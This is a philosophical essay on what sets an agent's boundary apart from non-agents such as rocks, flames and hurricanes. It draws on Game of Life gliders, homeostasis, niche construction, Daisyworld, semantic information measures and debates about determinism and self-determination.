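A process here takes the states of a cell and its eight neighbours and produces the cell's next state. It can bring a dead cell to life, kill a live one or leave either unchanged. The glider described earlier has one live cell in the top row, one at the right of the middle row and three in the bottom row. The left-hand cell of the middle row has three live neighbours and comes to life, while the bottom-left cell has one and dies. On the next tick, the newly live cell is one of three live neighbours that bring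 the bottom-left cell back to life. The process that brought the middle-row cell to life has therefore *enabled* the one that revives the bottom-left cell, because the later process needs its product.

A process at the glider's edge may depend on cells outside the glider, whose states are not known in advance. Beer and colleagues leave those cells blank and follow every way of filling them in that lets a glider continue. This produces a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two of the processes enable no others in the network. They correspond to cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves, which Beer and colleagues compare to waste.

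The network records only which processes enable which, not how the glider is laid out. But each process involves a three-by-three block of cells, and each link fixes how two blocks can fit together, so an algorithm can assemble the blocks like a jigsaw puzzle. The blocks form 16 arrangements, which are the 16 states of the glider. The links between these arrangements fall into the same six classes that Beer had found by trying every possible surrounding.

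To find the limits of viability, Beer and colleagues also had to include a second ring of 32 cells. When a glider moves, it takes over some cells from the first ring, and their next states depend partly on the second. The 22 glider cells, 24 first-ring cells and 32 second-ring cells have $2^{78}$ possible arrangements. About 144 quadrillion of them have a glider in the middle, and in about 183 trillion of those, or 0.13%, the glider still exists after the next tick. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2014, when everything beyond the first ring was empty.

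A glider's survival thus depends on cells that lie outside the border its processes produce and do not touch that border. What counts as the glider's death is also partly a choice. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the organisation as the end of the glider, but acknowledge that the limits would be different if a pattern that broke up briefly and re-formed at once still counted as the same one.

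Gaul uses the second ring to argue against adaptivity. A glider can't avoid the limits of its viability by detecting them, because they depend partly on cells that can't affect it until a tick later. He also argues that the limits already reflect everything the glider can do. A glider that is going to survive was never on a course towards destruction, so it can't have changed course to avoid being destroyed.

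Neither argument seems decisive against Di Paolo. His definition requires a system to respond differently to different tendencies, which it can do through a proxy. Beer and colleagues cite earlier models in which an agent survives by responding to something that usually accompanies danger, although this can be more fragile than sensing the danger itself. Gaul replies that only an observer can connect the proxy with the limit. Gaul's other argument does show that "would otherwise have died" needs a comparison, usually with the same system without some part. He grants that such a comparison can be useful but thinks it reflects the observer's interests. But a biologist who disabled a bacterium's sugar receptors to see whether it starves would choose only which part to disable, not the outcome.

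Beer (2014) had a different reason to doubt that adaptivity needs to be added. A glider that survives a disturbance may end up in a different state and so respond differently to the next one, and he thinks such ordinary dynamics may be enough for adaptive behaviour. But it isn't clear that this amounts to regulation. Many of the disturbances that a glider survives turn it around, but this doesn't generally make it safer, and most wedges that survive the first tick are gone by the second.

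### Bigger neighbourhoods and a block that does nothing

Gaul extended the method to Larger than Life, a family of games in which a cell responds to a wider area. In one of them, the neighbourhood is an 11-by-11 square. A dead cell comes to life if 34 to 45 cells in the square are live, and a live cell stays live if the count, including itself, is between 34 and 58. This game has moving patterns called bugs, a 7-by-5 "blinker" that alternates between two forms, and a 6-by-6 block that never changes. Gaul worked out networks of processes for patterns of each kind and used them to derive what the patterns can survive. He then did the same for RealLife, where space is continuous but time still moves in steps.

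The method left gaps in the reconstructed shape of some blinkers, because some of their processes contributed nothing to the rest of the pattern and nothing in the pattern produced the cells at their centres. Gaul could fill the gaps only by assuming that the missing cells were dead. He thinks the problem may be peculiar to these games, in which parts can't move and every product is used at once.

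In the Game of Life, a block is a two-by-two square of live cells, each of which survives because the other three are next to it. The block is autopoietic by Gaul's criteria, although its only way of surviving is to stay exactly as it is. A live cell on its own dies at the next tick, whereas the parts of a rock, as Montévil and Mossio observe, don't dissolve when someone breaks it. But this difference comes from the game's physics, in which no live cell can last without support. Self-production is therefore much less of an achievement in the Game of Life than in our world, where a piece of stone can last on its own.

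A related doubt is whether a glider is a good model of a living thing. It spends no energy, because the game has none, and it doesn't have to hold its parts together against diffusion. The game has no counterpart to Kauffman's work cycle or to the flow of energy and matter that Montévil and Mossio think every organism has to channel. Gaul acknowledges these gaps and hopes to move on to models that include diffusion and are closer to real fluids. The defence of using the glider for now is that it can fall apart, its processes depend on one another, and every step from the rules to its limits can be checked. This makes it a good test of whether the idea of a self-produced border is coherent. We can't use it to determine whether a border made by a glider and one made by a metabolism have enough in common to come under the same theory.

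### Flames, gut bacteria and air

A candle flame nearly passes the test for self-production. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and feeds the flame. The hot gas also rises and draws in fresh air. A hurricane keeps itself going in a similar way. Its winds gather moisture from a warm sea, and the moisture condenses, releasing the heat that drives the winds.

Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that a system determines itself only if it has a network of constraints that depend on one another, so a circular process is not enough. This seems to exclude the candle. The wick and the solid wax shape the burning, but a candlemaker produced them and the flame only uses them up. The flame maintains only a single pattern of flow. The hurricane is harder to exclude, because we could describe the inflow near the sea, the wall of rising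 air and the outflow at the top as three constraints that sustain one another. Whether a hurricane has such a network may then depend on how finely we divide it.

The philosopher Justin Garson makes this kind of objection, arguing that closure of constraints applies to many simple systems that do not seem to be alive. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for life, and whether some complex chemical systems might have it too. One can also defend closure as a guide to building models and designing experiments rather than as a definition of life. If a hurricane does have closure, that may not matter much for the boundary of an agent. Having a border of its own meets only the first of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, and a hurricane weakening over cold water does not turn back towards warm water to keep itself going.

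Organisms that depend on each other are a bigger problem for the closure test. A person's gut bacteria break down food that the person could not otherwise digest, and the person keeps them warm and fed. Since each maintains the other, the test appears to put the bacteria inside the person's border. But each bacterium also has its own closed set of constraints. Closure can therefore pick out both the bacterium and the person with all their bacteria, but it doesn't single out either as *the* individual.

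The body uses up oxygen, which makes oxygen a resource and not a constraint, so air seems an easier case. But plants make the oxygen and use the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out. Following these dependencies leads from a person's lungs to the world's forests and back, so the closed set may be the whole biosphere.

The best reply relies on the time scale in Montévil and Mossio's definition. Someone whose lungs fail dies within minutes, but if all plants stopped making oxygen, the oxygen already in the atmosphere would outlast everyone now alive. Over hours or days, a person's constraints depend on the lungs and hardly at all on plants making oxygen. Gut bacteria fall somewhere in between. Choosing a time scale therefore gives a definite border, but a longer time scale may bring more inside it. To use the agent's own lifetime as the time scale, we would first have to know whether the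 agent was a bacterium, a person or a biosphere.

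## What homeostasis and niche construction add to the causal powers of a rock

A boulder is not alive by the test of self-production. But it can outlast every animal around it, resist being pushed and divert a stream, so a thing's durability, resistance to force and effects on its surroundings are not evidence that it is an agent.

Homeostasis and niche construction look more promising as ways to tell organisms from rocks, though the distinction is harder to draw than it first seems. In *homeostasis*, a system holds a variable within limits by compensating for disturbances, as a mammal does with its temperature. In *niche construction*, organisms change their surroundings in ways that alter the conditions they or their descendants live under.

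### A warm body and a hot spring

A passive body exchanges heat with its surroundings until the two have the same temperature. A regulated body also corrects its own temperature, which adds a second term to the equation:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-k(T-T_e)-g(T-T^*)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature of the body, $T_e$ that of the surroundings and $T^*$ the target. The number $k$ measures how easily heat leaks through the skin, and $g$ measures how strongly the body corrects an error. The temperature settles where the two terms cancel:

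$$T=\frac{kT_e+gT^*}{k+g}$$

With $k=1$, $g=9$ and $T^*=37$, this is $0.1\,T_e+33.3$. If the surroundings cool from 37 to 27 degrees, the regulated body cools only to 36, while a passive one cools to 27.

But the same equation also describes a rock lying partly in a hot spring. Suppose the spring is at 37 degrees and exchanges heat with the rock nine times as readily as the air does. When the air cools by 10 degrees, the rock cools by 1 degree too, although it regulates nothing. So neither a steady temperature nor an equation with a target in it is enough to show regulation.

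A marble in a bowl is a simpler case of the same problem. If we push it aside, it rolls back to the bottom, and if the bowl is full of thick oil, the marble's speed is roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom. According to Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the usual marks of goal-directed behaviour are persistence and plasticity. A persistent system keeps to its course despite disturbances, and a plastic one changes course to allow for them. The marble is persistent but not very plastic, because a small ridge across the bowl can stop it for good. Animals are more plastic. A cheetah turns left when the gazelle jumps left, and a cold mammal may shiver, curl up or move into the sun. But plasticity comes in degrees, and a thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off has very little of it.

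Another difference between the marble and the mammal is the source of the energy. With the surroundings at 27 degrees, the regulated body has to produce 9 units of heat an hour to stay at 36. At 17 degrees, it has to produce 18. The energy for this heat comes from the body's own store of fuel, whereas whoever pushed the marble supplied all the energy for its return. Requiring a store of fuel rules out the marble and the rock in the spring, but not a candle flame.

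A mammal also differs from a marble in a bowl or a thermostat in what happens when the correction fails. A mammal that gets too cold dies and its tissues decay, whereas a marble knocked out of its bowl is still a marble and a thermostat is unharmed by a cold room. Fulda draws a related distinction between thermostats, whose goals come from their designers, and organisms, whose goals are their own. The mammal's death when regulation fails gives some physical content to the idea that its goal is its own.

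Lastly, the mammal's correction, unlike the marble's, depends on a signal. A thermostat with ice held against its sensor will heat a room that is already warm. Physiologists have produced a similar error in mammals by warming the hypothalamus, a small region of the brain, which makes the animal shed heat it doesn't need to lose. This kind of error can't happen with a marble, because only the slope under it moves it, and no separate signal indicates where the bottom is.

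### Scrambling the information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, combine dependence on information with the risk of perishing in a single test. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to go on existing. To measure it, one proceeds as follows:

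1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a length of time and a probability distribution over their starting states.
2. Choose a *viability function*, which gives a number for how far the system still exists at the end.
3. Let the system and environment run, and record the viability.
4. Go back to the start and pair each system with an environment drawn at random. The same kinds of system and environment are present in the same proportions, but neither now carries information about the other. Run them again and record the viability.
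5. Subtract the second viability from the first. The difference is the *value of information*.
6. Try partial scrambles, which erase some distinctions and keep others. Find the one that erases the most information without changing the viability. The number of bits left is the amount of semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability function is the negative of the system's entropy, so it falls as the system's possible states spread out. They chose it because living states are extremely rare. According to an estimate they cite, only about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is alive. A system whose possible states are widely spread is therefore almost certainly dead. But a system with low entropy isn't necessarily alive, because it can be in a state that doesn't help it survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that this measure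 doesn't track whether a system remains the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

Swapping rocks between fields would make almost no difference to how many had crumbled to dust a year later, so information has very little value for a rock. Moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would also make almost no difference to how many survived the next hour, so information has very little value for them over that time, even though a hurricane needs a constant supply of energy. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where would probably do badly if moved to a strange forest, so information has a high value for the bird.

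They also calculate an example in which food lies in one of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle place and knows where the food is. It can eat food in its own place or a neighboring one, and it dies if it goes too long without eating. Knowing which of the five places has the food takes $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits. But the agent can already reach the middle three places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives about 1.37 bits of semantic information. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival. Scrambling all the agent's information about the food lowers its viability after five steps by 22.1 bits. This is about 9.5 times the information it had, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's accounting the benefit of the information far exceeds the minimum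 needed to acquire it.

Information can also be harmful. In a variant of the example, the agent moves away from the food, and its information has negative value. The theory can therefore describe mistakes.

A swimming bacterium may start with no information about its surroundings and acquire it as it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the information that flows in at each step and leave the starting states unchanged. They suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. Unlike the models of Hutter and Critch, this account is not symmetrical, because only the bacterium, and not the nutrient solution, needs information about the other to survive.

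By this test, though, the regulated body oddly resembles the hurricane. Its correction depends only on its own temperature, so if we swap such bodies between mild days and cool ones, each soon settles at the temperature its new surroundings allow, and the scrambling does almost no harm. The information that keeps a body warm passes within it, from thermometer to furnace. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest scrambling information inside a system to study homeostasis, but leave this for later work.

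Whether information counts as internal depends on the system's border, which the test takes as given. If the system is the thermostat alone, random readings do it no harm. If it is the whole house, random readings let the temperature drift, but the fault is then inside the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the division of the world that gives the most semantic information, but they have not carried out this search or settled which of their measures it should maximise.

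### How much a forager needs to know

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the test to a simulated animal foraging on a flat square. The forager moves at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. It picks up any food within a distance $r$ and can sense food within a larger distance $R$. When it senses food, it turns towards the food and moves in a straight line until it finds something to eat. Food keeps appearing at random places and decaying. The forager dies when its fuel runs out, and its viability is its average lifetime.

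Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. At noise level $\eta$, the forager sets off in a direction that may be wrong by any angle up to $180\eta$ degrees either way. Each sighting provides $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits. At $\eta=1$ the direction is completely random and the forager learns nothing from a sighting. The team ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels, and the forager always started with half a tank of fuel.

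Small errors hardly mattered. The average lifetime stayed almost level as the noise increased, then fell steeply. The drop begins where the forager first becomes able to miss food that it has sensed at the edge of its range, which happens when

$$\sin(\pi\eta_c)=\frac{r}{R}$$

In the simulations, $R$ was four times $r$, so the critical error is about 14.5 degrees either way, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits per sighting. Any further precision only saves the forager a slight detour. The threshold depends only on the two distances, not on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel. It also did not change when Sowinski and colleagues replaced the straight-line search with three kinds of random wandering.

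A forager with a completely random sensor still comes across some food by chance. Its expected lifetime is

$$V(0)=\frac{s_0/\mu}{1-v/v^*}$$

where $s_0$ is the fuel it starts with, $\mu$ is the rate at which it burns fuel, $v$ is its speed, and $v^*$ is the speed at which chance finds alone would pay for the journey. At the speed used for the main results, $v$ is 40% of $v^*$. Half a tank therefore lasts about as long as 0.83 of a tank would with no food at all. As $v$ approaches $v^*$, the expected lifetime grows without limit, even though the forager's sensor tells it nothing about direction.

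This last result is awkward for semantic information as a measure of agency. If the same forager, with the same sensor and habits, were in a field so full of food that it never had to search, scrambling would do it no harm, and by this test it would be no more of an agent than a rock. The measure describes a system in a particular environment over a particular time. A bacterium in a rich broth might also score low, though it could still swim towards food if the broth ran out.

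The two groups also describe viability differently. Sowinski and colleagues present it as determined by the system itself rather than imposed from outside as a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though one might eventually derive it from the dynamics. Their description seems more accurate for the foraging model, because the modellers decided that an empty tank means death.

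### Which states lead to death

*Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) maps every starting state to its outcome, because an average lifetime doesn't show which individuals survive or why. It builds on the work of the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who pictured an organism's physiological limits as the edge of a region in a space of possible states. The organism is alive as long as its state stays inside that region.

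In McShaffrey and Beer's version, each point in the space gives the state of both the agent and its environment. The agent dies when its path reaches the edge of the region heading outwards. The model then deletes the agent's variables and continues with the environment alone. A starting state is *asymptotically viable* if the agent never dies and *transiently viable* if it eventually does. An outcome is robust if all sufficiently similar starting states share it, so a state exactly on the edge cannot have a robust outcome.

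The usual mathematics of long-run behaviour is not enough to draw this map. Suppose two of the regulated bodies are in surroundings at 27 degrees, where each burns 9 units of fuel an hour, and food will arrive in three hours. One body has 30 units of fuel and the other has 20. Both are heading for the same steady temperature of 36 degrees, but the second runs out of fuel after a little over two hours and dies. Someone who calculated only the steady temperature would miss this.

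McShaffrey and Beer show how to find the surfaces that separate the different outcomes, and use these surfaces to map all the fates of a network inside a cell, a moving cell with the same physiology, and two cells that affect each other. They say that earlier methods mostly had to sample many starting states one by one, and that none could handle the death of more than one agent.

The method takes as given both the limits of survival and the division between agents and environment. We could draw the same kind of map for the marble by counting it as alive while it is in the bowl, so that it would survive gentle pushes but not hard ones. But deleting its variables at "death" would make no sense, because a marble on the floor still has a position and a speed. An organism's variables do stop applying, since a dead animal has no heart rate. This difference is real, but the modeller must already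 know about it to decide when to delete variables.

### Does a rock have an inside?

Supporters of the free energy principle, which treats anything that persists behind a statistical screen as if it inferred what lies beyond, have their own way of separating rocks from agents. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, call anything with such a screen a particle and sort particles into kinds:

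| Kind of particle | Condition |
|---|---|
| inert | it has no active states |
| active | it has active states |
| conservative | it is active, and random fluctuations in its own states are negligible |
| strange | it is conservative, and its active states don't directly influence its internal states |

Active states are the parts of the boundary that the inside can influence. Without them, nobody outside can observe whether the inside is inferring anything. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They restrict their claims about mind-like behaviour to active particles, which they say rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind.

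A rock doesn't seem to be inert in this sense. After a sunny day, the warm core of a boulder heats its outer layers. We could treat the outermost grains as sensory states and the layer just beneath them as active ones, since the core influences that layer. The boulder is also large enough for its random fluctuations to average out, and Friston and colleagues say one could argue that all large particles are conservative for this reason. A boulder would then belong to a class of particles that, in their words, "look as if they have purposeful behaviour".

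The category of strange particles does distinguish rocks from thermostats. In a boulder, neighbouring layers exchange heat in both directions, so the active layer directly influences the core. In a thermostat, the switch turns on the boiler, but the boiler affects the switch only by warming the room and hence the thermometer. The thermostat therefore has the pattern of a strange particle. Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour, because such a particle can look as if it infers its own actions. However, the pattern of influences alone does not distinguish thermostats from animals.

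One supporter of the approach also argued, in an online discussion, that a rock has no interior. If we press on its surface, the whole rock moves, so every part of it acts as surface. If we cut off a layer, we find more rock, whereas an animal that loses its outer layer usually dies. A gas, by contrast, has plenty of interior but no lasting boundary.

A critic replied that we can draw a boundary at the rock's surface, and that the inside is independent of the outside once we know the boundary's state. The critic also tests definitions of agency on black holes, whose internal state doesn't simply copy what falls in. If that is enough to give a black hole an interior, it may count as an agent. The supporter speculated that it might be one, with only internal actions.

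The critic seems right about the rock. Rigidity makes the whole rock respond at once to a push, but not to a change in temperature. The middle of a cubic metre of stone takes many hours to warm or cool after the surface does, and until then its temperature still reflects earlier weather. The point about cutting off a layer is better, but it concerns whether the inside depends on its boundary to survive, not whether the rock has an inside.

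The *Watt governor* of a steam engine illustrates a further problem with reading inference into the dynamics. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage narrows the steam valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous as an example of control without representation of the thing controlled. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, nevertheless found a statistical model of a steam engine for which the governor's motions amount to reducing prediction errors. They concluded that such a model is an observer's description of the governor and need not be stored inside it. They also warned that virtually any system may allow such a description. If so, showing that a system can be read as predicting its surroundings does little to show that it is an agent.

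### Two dams

So far the regulated variable has been inside the system or near it, while beavers regulate the level of a whole lake. A landslide and a family of beavers can each block a valley and create the same lake, which drowns the same trees and attracts the same ducks. But water running over a landslide dam may cut a deepening channel until the lake drains. Beavers plug leaks with mud and sticks, so the level of their lake stays more stable, like a mammal's body temperature.

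Lars Wilsson in Sweden and P. B. Richard in France, who published experiments on beavers in the 1960s and 1970s, played the animals recordings of running water. The beavers piled building material near the loudspeaker, although no water was escaping there. As with a thermostat that has ice on it, the correction depended on a signal that could be false. But sound doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the beavers responded to the loudspeaker only after a considerable time, and they also plugged pipes that drained the pond silently through openings several metres upstream of the dam.

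The standard account of such behaviour is *Niche Construction* (2003), by Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman. In their definition, an organism constructs its niche when it actively changes the relation between its own features and the factors in its environment, either by altering its surroundings where it is or by moving somewhere else. They call niche construction *inceptive* when it starts a change, as in building the first dam, and *counteractive* when it cancels one, as in mending a leak. Counteractive niche construction is therefore a kind of homeostasis outside the body.

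The definition is broad enough to include by-products, such as the oxygen that early photosynthetic bacteria released as waste, which transformed the conditions of life for everything after them. The biologist Richard Dawkins objected in 2004 to calling such by-products construction. He proposed reserving "niche construction" for changes that are adaptations, which natural selection has favoured because of how they affect the organism's surroundings, and using "niche changing" for the rest. A beaver's lake is niche construction in his sense, and part of what he calls the *extended phenotype*, the effects of a gene that reach beyond the body carrying it. Odling-Smee and colleagues have a good reason to include both kinds of change in evolutionary biology, because by-products can alter natural selection just as strongly. Dawkins's distinction is more useful for the question of agency, since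 a rock also changes the niches around it.

But his test depends on the past. A beaver assembled atom by atom this morning would have no evolutionary history, so its dam would not qualify, even if the beaver mended every leak. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly object that theories defining meaning through natural selection can't cover protocells or artificial organisms. Repair can be observed in the present, by breaching the dam and seeing whether the beaver mends it.

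Neither test implies that the dam is part of the beaver. Dawkins extends the reach of the genes but leaves the organism's boundary at its skin. The case for including the dam is stronger on the closure-of-constraints view, because beavers maintain the dam and depend on the deep water behind it to protect the entrance to their lodge.

### The mound as an organ

In *The Extended Organism* (2000), the physiologist J. Scott Turner goes further than Dawkins, arguing that structures animals build can be organs in the same sense as a lung or a kidney. His main example is the mound of the African termite *Macrotermes michaelseni*. The colony lives mostly in a nest below the mound, where it grows fungus for food. The termites and fungus use a lot of oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, and the mound helps exchange these gases with the outside air.

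The entomologist Martin Lüscher had earlier proposed that the colony's own heat drives the ventilation. In his account, warm air rises through the middle of the mound, loses carbon dioxide near the porous surface and sinks again. Turner tested this by releasing a tracer gas inside mounds and tracking how it spread. His results, published in 2001, did not fit a steady circulation. Gusts of wind seemed to push and pull air in the mound's tunnels, and he compared the resulting mixture of flows to breathing.

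King, Ocko and Mahadevan (2015) found another mechanism in the mounds of an Indian species, *Odontotermes obesus*. They measured the slow air currents inside directly. By day, the thin outer channels warm faster than the centre, so air rises near the surface and sinks in the middle. At night the flow reverses. Carbon dioxide builds up in the nest during the day, and the reversed flow carries it away. The daily rise and fall of the outside temperature powers these currents.

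These measurements partly count against Turner. If sunlight and the shape of the mound drive the air, an abandoned mound should go on ventilating an empty nest until rain spoils its shape. In that respect, the mound is more like the rock in the hot spring than like a shivering mammal. But lungs also rely on physical processes that need no guidance, such as the diffusion of oxygen into the blood. The termites regulate by building. They carry soil up into the mound as the weather wears it away, and when something breaks the wall, workers gather and seal the hole.

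So Turner has a good case that the mound takes part in the colony's regulation, but it's less clear that this makes the mound part of an organism. A warm house also keeps its owner alive, and the owner mends the roof, but few people would call the roof an organ. Turner could reply that people can move house more easily than a termite colony can replace its mound. That makes the border a matter of degree, which depends on how badly the inhabitants need the structure and how quickly they could replace it.

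### Regulation by daisies

Turner's mound has termites that we can identify as regulators, but Andrew Watson and James Lovelock described a case in 1983 in which nothing in particular does the regulating. Their imaginary planet, Daisyworld, has only black and white daisies. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the ground around them, while white ones reflect it and keep their ground cooler. Both kinds grow best at 22.5 degrees and suffer equally when they are too warm or too cold.

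In a simplified version of the model, the ground under the black daisies is always 10 degrees warmer than the ground under the white ones. If both populations are steady, they must be growing at the same rate, so they have to be equally far from the best temperature. That puts the black daisies at 27.5 degrees and the white ones at 17.5. The average temperature of the planet is then

$$T=32.5-20A$$

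where $A$ is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. Now suppose the sun becomes 20% brighter. Without daisies, the planet would warm from about 27 to 41 degrees. With daisies, the white ones spread, the planet reflects more light, and its temperature actually falls slightly, from about 21.8 to 20.1 degrees.

The planet's temperature changes by 1.7 degrees instead of 14. This is nearly as good as the regulation of the body with $g=9$, which would change by 1.4 degrees, yet no daisy measures the planet's temperature or has a target for it. Each just grows faster or slower depending on the temperature where it stands. The daisies also don't surround the thing they regulate. If we draw the regulator's border around the daisies, we leave out the ground and the sunlight, which are just as necessary to the feedback. If we draw it around the whole planet, we get a regulated system whose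 border has nothing to do with how the regulation works.

Daisyworld also differs from the marble in a bowl because it runs on a constant supply of energy and its daisies die if the regulation fails. But the regulation works only because Watson and Lovelock chose effects that happen to help. Black daisies do well in the cold and also warm the planet. If they cooled it instead, their growth would make every cold spell worse. *Darwinian Daisyworld* (Robertson and Robinson, 1998) found another weakness in the model. When the daisies could adapt to whatever temperature they experienced, the planet largely lost its regulation because the daisies no longer needed it.

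## Self-determination: how far a system fixes its own next state

One way to draw an agent's boundary is around whatever fixes its own next state. But in a deterministic world, where each complete state fixes the next, it is unclear in what sense any part of the world determines itself. Daisies regulate their planet without deciding anything, since each just grows as well as its local temperature allows. It is hard to see why a beaver or a person is any different, because the state of the world a thousand years ago already fixed what they do today.

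### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave this worry its best-known form, the *consequence argument*. Hoefer (2016), in a review of *How Physics Makes Us Free*, sets it out in five steps:

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together entail everything about the future.
2. We have no control over the past.
3. We have no control over the laws.
4. The past and the laws entail our actions.
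5. So we have no control over our actions.

In the book under review, the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael rejects the second and third premises. She points out against the second that the laws of classical physics work equally well in both directions of time. The future and the laws together entail our actions, just as the past and the laws do, yet nobody feels controlled by the future. She rejects the third by treating the laws of the whole universe as summaries of everything that ever happens, including what we do.

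Both replies are open to objection. The first does not carry over to the Game of Life, whose rule fixes the next state but not the previous one. For example, an empty grid and a grid with a single live cell both lead to an empty grid. On the second reply, Deng and Landsman, in *Does physics make us free?*, see a tension between Ismael's claim that the laws are not "in place" before we act and her view that the future exists just as much as the past. Hoefer thinks Ismael doesn't need to reject the third premise, because rejecting the second premise is enough.

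Ismael (2023) argues in *Rethinking Time and Determinism* that determinism relates complete states of the world, and that no local part of the past is enough to fix what comes next. A list of every event in a Newtonian universe up to now wouldn't settle what happens a moment later, because a larger universe could contain all the same events plus another body whose pull changes the outcome. To get a definite future, we have to add that the list contains everything there is.

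Relativity makes this limit more precise. Since no influence travels faster than light, what happens at a given place and time depends only on its *past light cone*, the events from which light could have reached it. A second later, the past light cone of the same place includes events that were outside the earlier one, and these may affect what happens there. Similarly, in the Game of Life, a cell's state a hundred ticks from now depends on 40,401 cells, so we can't tell whether a glider will last just by knowing everything about it and its immediate surroundings.

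A defender of the consequence argument can restate it as the claim that an agent's future follows from its past light cone plus whatever reaches it from outside later, and that the agent controls neither. Ismael replies that outside influences fix what an agent does only together with the state of its brain and body. When someone deliberates, processes in the brain regulate how much difference those influences make. She calls this *pivotal control* in the *Interview by Andres Lomena Cantos about How Physics Makes Us Free*. Fixing everything in a person's environment would not fix the person's behaviour, because the behaviour depends on the person's decisions. She finds this kind of control in *self-governing systems*, in which one part guides the behaviour of the whole. She compares them to a company whose executive committee collects information, decides and sends instructions back to the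 departments.

### Looking back from the end of a life

Ismael's *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024) takes up a difficulty raised by the physicist Carlo Rovelli. At the moment of someone's death, their past light cone is as large as it will ever be. A slice through it from long before their birth contains enough to fix everything they ever did. Their choices therefore seem to have been settled all along, even if nobody could have known it.

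Ismael accepts that the slice fixes the whole life but denies that the choices were *already* settled. In relativity, events outside a person's present light cone are neither earlier nor later than the person's here and now in any absolute sense. So there is no fact that these events had already happened, with their effects on the way, while the person was still deciding. She grants that it is still puzzling how a future can be open when we look forward and fixed when we look back.

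This reply depends on relativity, so it doesn't work in the Game of Life, where the whole grid has a definite present state that fixes everything a glider will ever do. But we can still ask what difference the glider's own state makes, by comparing what would happen if the glider were in another state and its surroundings were the same. This weaker kind of self-determination may be enough for drawing a boundary.

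Self-determination is also very common. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael allows that a rock rolling down a hill is an agent in a minimal sense, because some of what happens is what the rock does. A round stone and a flat one move differently on the same slope, so the surroundings alone don't fix how a rock moves. She also recognises that an agent's present state is a product of its past. She treats how far people make themselves as a question for philosophy, but in simple systems we can measure how much of the present state came from outside.

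### Measuring what comes from inside

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, take the division between system and environment as their starting point. They measure how much the system's present state tells us about its next state once we know the history of the environment. If we consider only the environment's present state, the measure is

$$I(S';S\mid E)=H(S'\mid E)-H(S'\mid S,E)$$

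where $S$ is the system's present state, $S'$ its next state and $E$ the state of the environment. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the next state that remains when we know the environment. If it is zero, the surroundings dictate what the system does. If it is above zero, the system meets the condition of non-heteronomy, which Biehl and Polani's definition of action also implies. The second term subtracts pure chance. A system that tosses a coin at every step has 1 bit in each term and scores 0, although its tosses would count as actions for Biehl and Polani.

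We use the environment's history because a system can store what its surroundings did to it earlier. Suppose a system has two cells, and the environment supplies a new random bit at each step. The first cell copies that bit, and the second copies whatever the first cell held before. If we know only the environment's present bit, the system scores 1 bit, because we need its own state to predict the second cell. If we also know the environment's previous bit, the score is 0, because that is the bit the second cell copies. Bertschinger (2009), in a short research report also called *Autonomy*, notes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. If we don't look back far enough, as in this example, we can mistake memory for autonomy.

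The measure can also understate a system's self-determination. Suppose a system keeps its own bit unchanged and forces the environment's bit to match it. Once we know the environment's bit, knowing the system's bit doesn't help us predict the system's next state, so the score is 0 even though the system controls both bits. In such cases, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and using the mutual information $I(S';S)$. When the system and environment influence each other, correlations alone can't show which is responsible, so we also need to know the causal connections.

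### Three kinds of individual

Bertschinger later joined David Krakauer and others in writing *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020). They define an individual as something that carries information from its past into its future. The approach relies on the fact that we can divide up what the present tells us about a system's next state in two ways:

$$I(S';S,E)=I(S';S)+I(S';E\mid S)=I(S';E)+I(S';S\mid E)$$

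In the first, we learn the system's state and then see what the environment adds. In the second, we learn about the environment first. Krakauer and colleagues use three of these terms to define three kinds of individuality:

| Kind of individuality | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| organismal | $I(S';S)$ | everything the system's own state predicts, including anything the environment predicts too |
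| colonial | $I(S';S\mid E)$ | what the system's state adds once we know the environment |
| environment-driven | $I(S';E\mid S)$ | what the environment adds once we know the system's state |

A one-bit system shows how these differ. Let the system's bit $S$ and the environment's bit $E$ be independent and fair, and consider three rules for the system's next state. The system can keep its own bit, copy the environment's bit, or take the "exclusive or" (*xor*) of the two, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

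| Rule | $I(S';S)$ | $I(S';S\mid E)$ | $I(S';E\mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S'=S$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $S'=E$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $S'=S\ \mathrm{xor}\ E$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

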